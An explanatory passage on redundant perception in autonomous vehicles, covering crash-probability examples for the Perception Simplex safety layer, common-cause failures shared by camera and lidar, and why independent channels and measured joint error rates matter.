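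For example, suppose wrong markings alone cause a crash with probability 0.2, a missed obstacle alone causes one with probability 0.5, and wrong markings disable the newer design's safety check half the time. When both faults occur, the probability of a crash is 0.6 with no safety layer, 0.2 with *Perception Simplex* and 0.4 with the newer design. The newer design's extra risk may be worthwhile if the car brakes needlessly much less often and the two faults rarely occur together.

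### Failures that two channels share

The weak point in all these designs is their reliance on two faults rarely occurring together. Suppose a camera and a lidar system each miss one obstacle in 100. If the misses are independent, both systems miss the same obstacle about once in 10,000 obstacles. But if a tenth of each system's misses have a cause that disables both, such as heavy rain, they miss the same obstacle about once in 900. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Improving either system separately would prevent few joint misses, because nearly all of them come from the shared cause.

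Channels that share a sensor can fail together. The geometric program uses lidar, so dirt on the lidar could blind both it and the neural network it is meant to check. Bansal and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that no sensor fails. They also call lane and obstacle detection independent, meaning only that neither uses the other's output. In their test system, a single driving model produces both from the same camera and lidar data. Glare or an unfamiliar road could therefore spoil both at once, and their guarantee does not cover that case. Their analysis shows that the guarantee breaks if the safety layer uses anything that also feeds the obstacle detector it monitors.

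Shared training data can have the same effect even when the sensors are different. Apollo's camera and lidar detectors both missed the deer, although the camera measures colour and the lidar measures distance. The researchers do not explain why, but both detectors are neural networks, and probably neither had learned to recognise deer. The radar, which used the manufacturer's own detector, found the animal. A geometric check on the lidar data might also have found it, because such a check does not rely on either network's training data.

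A second perception channel is most useful if it differs from the first in both sensor and method. Even then, engineers have to measure how often the two fail together instead of multiplying their separate error rates. They need recordings with known object locations to do this, because comparing the channels cannot reveal an object that both missed.
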